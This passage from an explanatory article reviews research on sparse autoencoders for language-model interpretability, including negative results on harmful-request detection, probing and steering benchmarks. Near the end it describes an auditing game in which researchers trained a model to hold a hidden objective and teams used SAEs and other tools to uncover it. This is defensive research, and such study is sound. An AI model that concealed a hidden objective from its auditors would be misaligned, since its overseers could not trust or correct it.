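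So agents may ease the shortage of people who can write a data pipeline while increasing the need for people who can tell whether a finding is real. Anthropic is still looking for people who can write pipelines. In its current job advertisement, it welcomes applicants who work well with Claude and asks for at least five to ten years of experience building software.

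## The case that the method is the limit

Better systems let researchers train larger SAEs, but larger SAEs are worth building only if their features are useful. Critics accept that SAEs scale but argue that simpler methods usually beat them at practical ("downstream") tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. If they are right, more engineers would mainly produce larger SAEs that are still usually worse than simpler methods at these tasks.

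### Doubts in 2024

Anthropic's own researchers raised several of these doubts. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows what the true features of a language model are, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against them and must rely on proxies such as the loss.

Anthropic's interpretability team thought its largest SAE was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer it studied. Finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet had. The team didn't expect more hardware to solve this, and wrote that the field "must find significantly more efficient algorithms".

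In July 2024, Anthropic published research notes in which Chris Olah, who guided the Sonnet project, gave an example of how much the SAE missed. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, all of them rarer. He called these features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks and thought the rarest might stay out of reach without a breakthrough.

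Another note, "The Next Five Hurdles", was about what still stood between researchers and a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. Olah would have put superposition first a year earlier, but thought SAEs had since made significant progress on it. The obstacles that Templeton and colleagues had described in May give an idea of the work that remained:

- **Cross-layer superposition:** A model may spread one feature over several layers, so an SAE trained on a single layer may capture only part of it.
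- **Attention superposition:** Features may also overlap across the several heads that make up a layer's attention part.
- **Interference weights:** Because feature directions overlap, two features can appear to be connected when the model makes no use of the connection.

These are mainly scientific problems, and a faster shuffle wouldn't solve them. Olah was still optimistic, because researchers could work on the hurdles in parallel and few people had tried yet. But at least one of them, interference, proved hard to solve. A year later, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called it a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model's circuits in general rather than its behaviour on one example. They had studied attribution graphs, which cover one example at a time, mainly to avoid it.

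Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had a more practical complaint, mainly that Anthropic had shown striking examples without testing SAEs against other ways of changing a model's behaviour. Before the Sonnet paper came out, Casper made ten predictions about what it would contain. He was most confident, at 99%, that people would look at the texts that activate a feature and judge whether they seemed coherent. According to the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, the first three predictions came true and the others didn't. The market was on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Sonnet, and it resolved to no.

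Defenders replied that the paper's purpose was to test scale. That is fair, since Templeton and colleagues weren't looking for the best way to steer. They did compare SAE features with another method for a few concepts, subtracting the model's activations on examples without the concept from its activations on examples with it. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and steering with them mostly failed, even where steering with SAE features had worked. But they used very few examples, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether SAEs had a compelling advantage in practice.

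### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful requests to the instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one concept. A probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to rely on the relevant concepts, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

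They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples, some containing jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). They tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

The team scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. The original SAEs hadn't been trained on any conversations written by the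 model, but further training on such conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the trouble was that the SAE lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The language model also predicts text less well without the missing information. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a leading SAE's reconstruction usually lowers a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

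However, the linear probe was almost perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied it on this test. SAEs also helped the team improve the probe's training data. While inspecting features, the team noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and it removed this and other giveaways before training the final classifiers.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect SAE, with every concept in its own feature, might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a tool defended on practical grounds should work on tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's point matters to anyone judging whether SAEs describe a model correctly, but much less to a company that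 needs to detect harmful requests, because the linear probe is better and cheaper.

Google DeepMind decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of several negative results, including those from other groups, and because SAEs had rarely beaten good alternatives. It also suspected that the field had invested too much in them. It kept SAEs as one tool among others, so its release of Gemma Scope 2 later that year did not reverse that decision.

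### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task could be a bad fit for SAEs, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind study, so the two negative results are not fully independent.

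The researchers tested whether someone who picks a method for each dataset by its score on validation data would do better on new data if SAE probes were among the options. They did this because trying many SAEs and reporting the best would have overstated how well SAEs perform. Under normal conditions, the person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly.

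The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the training labels. None of this gave SAEs a meaningful advantage on average. They also changed the test data in eight tasks, for instance by translating it, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so it represented something narrower than its description suggested.

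Kantamneni and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether larger SAEs narrow the gap. They compared dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features and found that size made relatively little difference. SAEs that allowed more active features per token made better probes. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

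These results don't rule out an advantage at much larger scale. The largest dictionary was only as big as the smallest one Anthropic trained for Sonnet, and both language models were fairly small. But a supporter of scaling has to explain why an improvement that didn't appear between 16,000 and 1 million features should appear at larger scale.

An Anthropic study from October 2024 had found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas most of Kantamneni and colleagues' probes used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% once they gave the competing probes a better way of using the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAEs with weaker probes.

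### Steering

Steering should suit SAEs better, since Golden Gate Claude was their most famous success. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model generated 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

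The steered model answered ordinary instructions while a method tried to bring the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept ($c$), how well the answer followed the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A model that mentions a bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half the instructions and measured the score on the other half. They tested separately how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. These are some of the averages:

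| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked, on average, more than five times as well as steering with an SAE. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored about 0.16 and 0.17, so the gap was wider on the larger model. Wu and colleagues reported one SAE result per layer, so their test doesn't show whether a bigger dictionary would have helped.

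Difference in means works much like the subtraction that mostly failed for Templeton and colleagues. Here, with far more examples, it beat SAEs on about 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. SAEs' early advantage may therefore have depended on having very few examples. However, linear probes steered worse than SAEs even though they detect concepts well.

Bad feature descriptions seem to have been a large part of the SAE's problem with detection. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the training examples instead of its description, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method, though the SAE still only matched counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

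Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also found a way to improve steering. They used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with about 131,000 features, and replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the sites, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench.

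This is good evidence that AxBench underrated SAEs, but the comparison with LoRA is loose. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from Wu and colleagues' 500 concepts and didn't run LoRA on their own concepts, which were simpler. Prompting did better on the simpler concepts, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the best matches from a large dictionary, whereas someone steering a model usually has a particular concept in mind. Prompting remained ahead, and they describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful in research than in products.

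### Searching for unknown concepts

In all these tests, the researchers chose a concept first and then looked for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), argue that this explains most of the disagreement. In their view, SAEs may be weaker than other methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. An SAE learns its features without labels, and a researcher can look through them for unexpected ones.

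The critics' own experiments partly support this. Google DeepMind doubted that it would have noticed the question marks in its training data if it had used only linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of those labels were wrong. But they later found that logistic regression led to the same discovery. They could also find accidental patterns by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages it scored highest. SAEs still have a practical advantage, because one dictionary offers many features to inspect and public websites already display them.

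In March 2025, Anthropic tested discovery more directly in an auditing game, where teams investigated a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. SAEs were among the tools that helped. Marks, who worked on the game, later said that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, had also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier without interpretability than the researchers had realised. Anthropic has since used SAE features to audit new models before release. Auditors don't know in advance what may be wrong with these models, so the case for discovery applies much better to this work than to detecting harmful requests.

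Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems, and sees more value in correcting a model when no data isolates the fault. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. They reduced the bias by removing the classifier's gender-related features, without needing examples labelled by gender. Here too, a simple alternative worked well, in this case deleting gendered words from the text. Marks took this as a sign that the task was too easy, and still expects interpretability to help where no such simple alternative exists.

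Discovery also depends on how many of a model's real features an SAE finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's SAEs for Sonnet explained at least 65%, but a figure of that size gives little assurance that an SAE has found most of the features that matter. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial ones. Marks never expected a complete list and thinks that a vague, partial picture can already be useful. Such a picture is enough for an auditor who finds a suspicious feature and can confirm it by other means, but finding nothing suspicious in it does not show that the model is safe.
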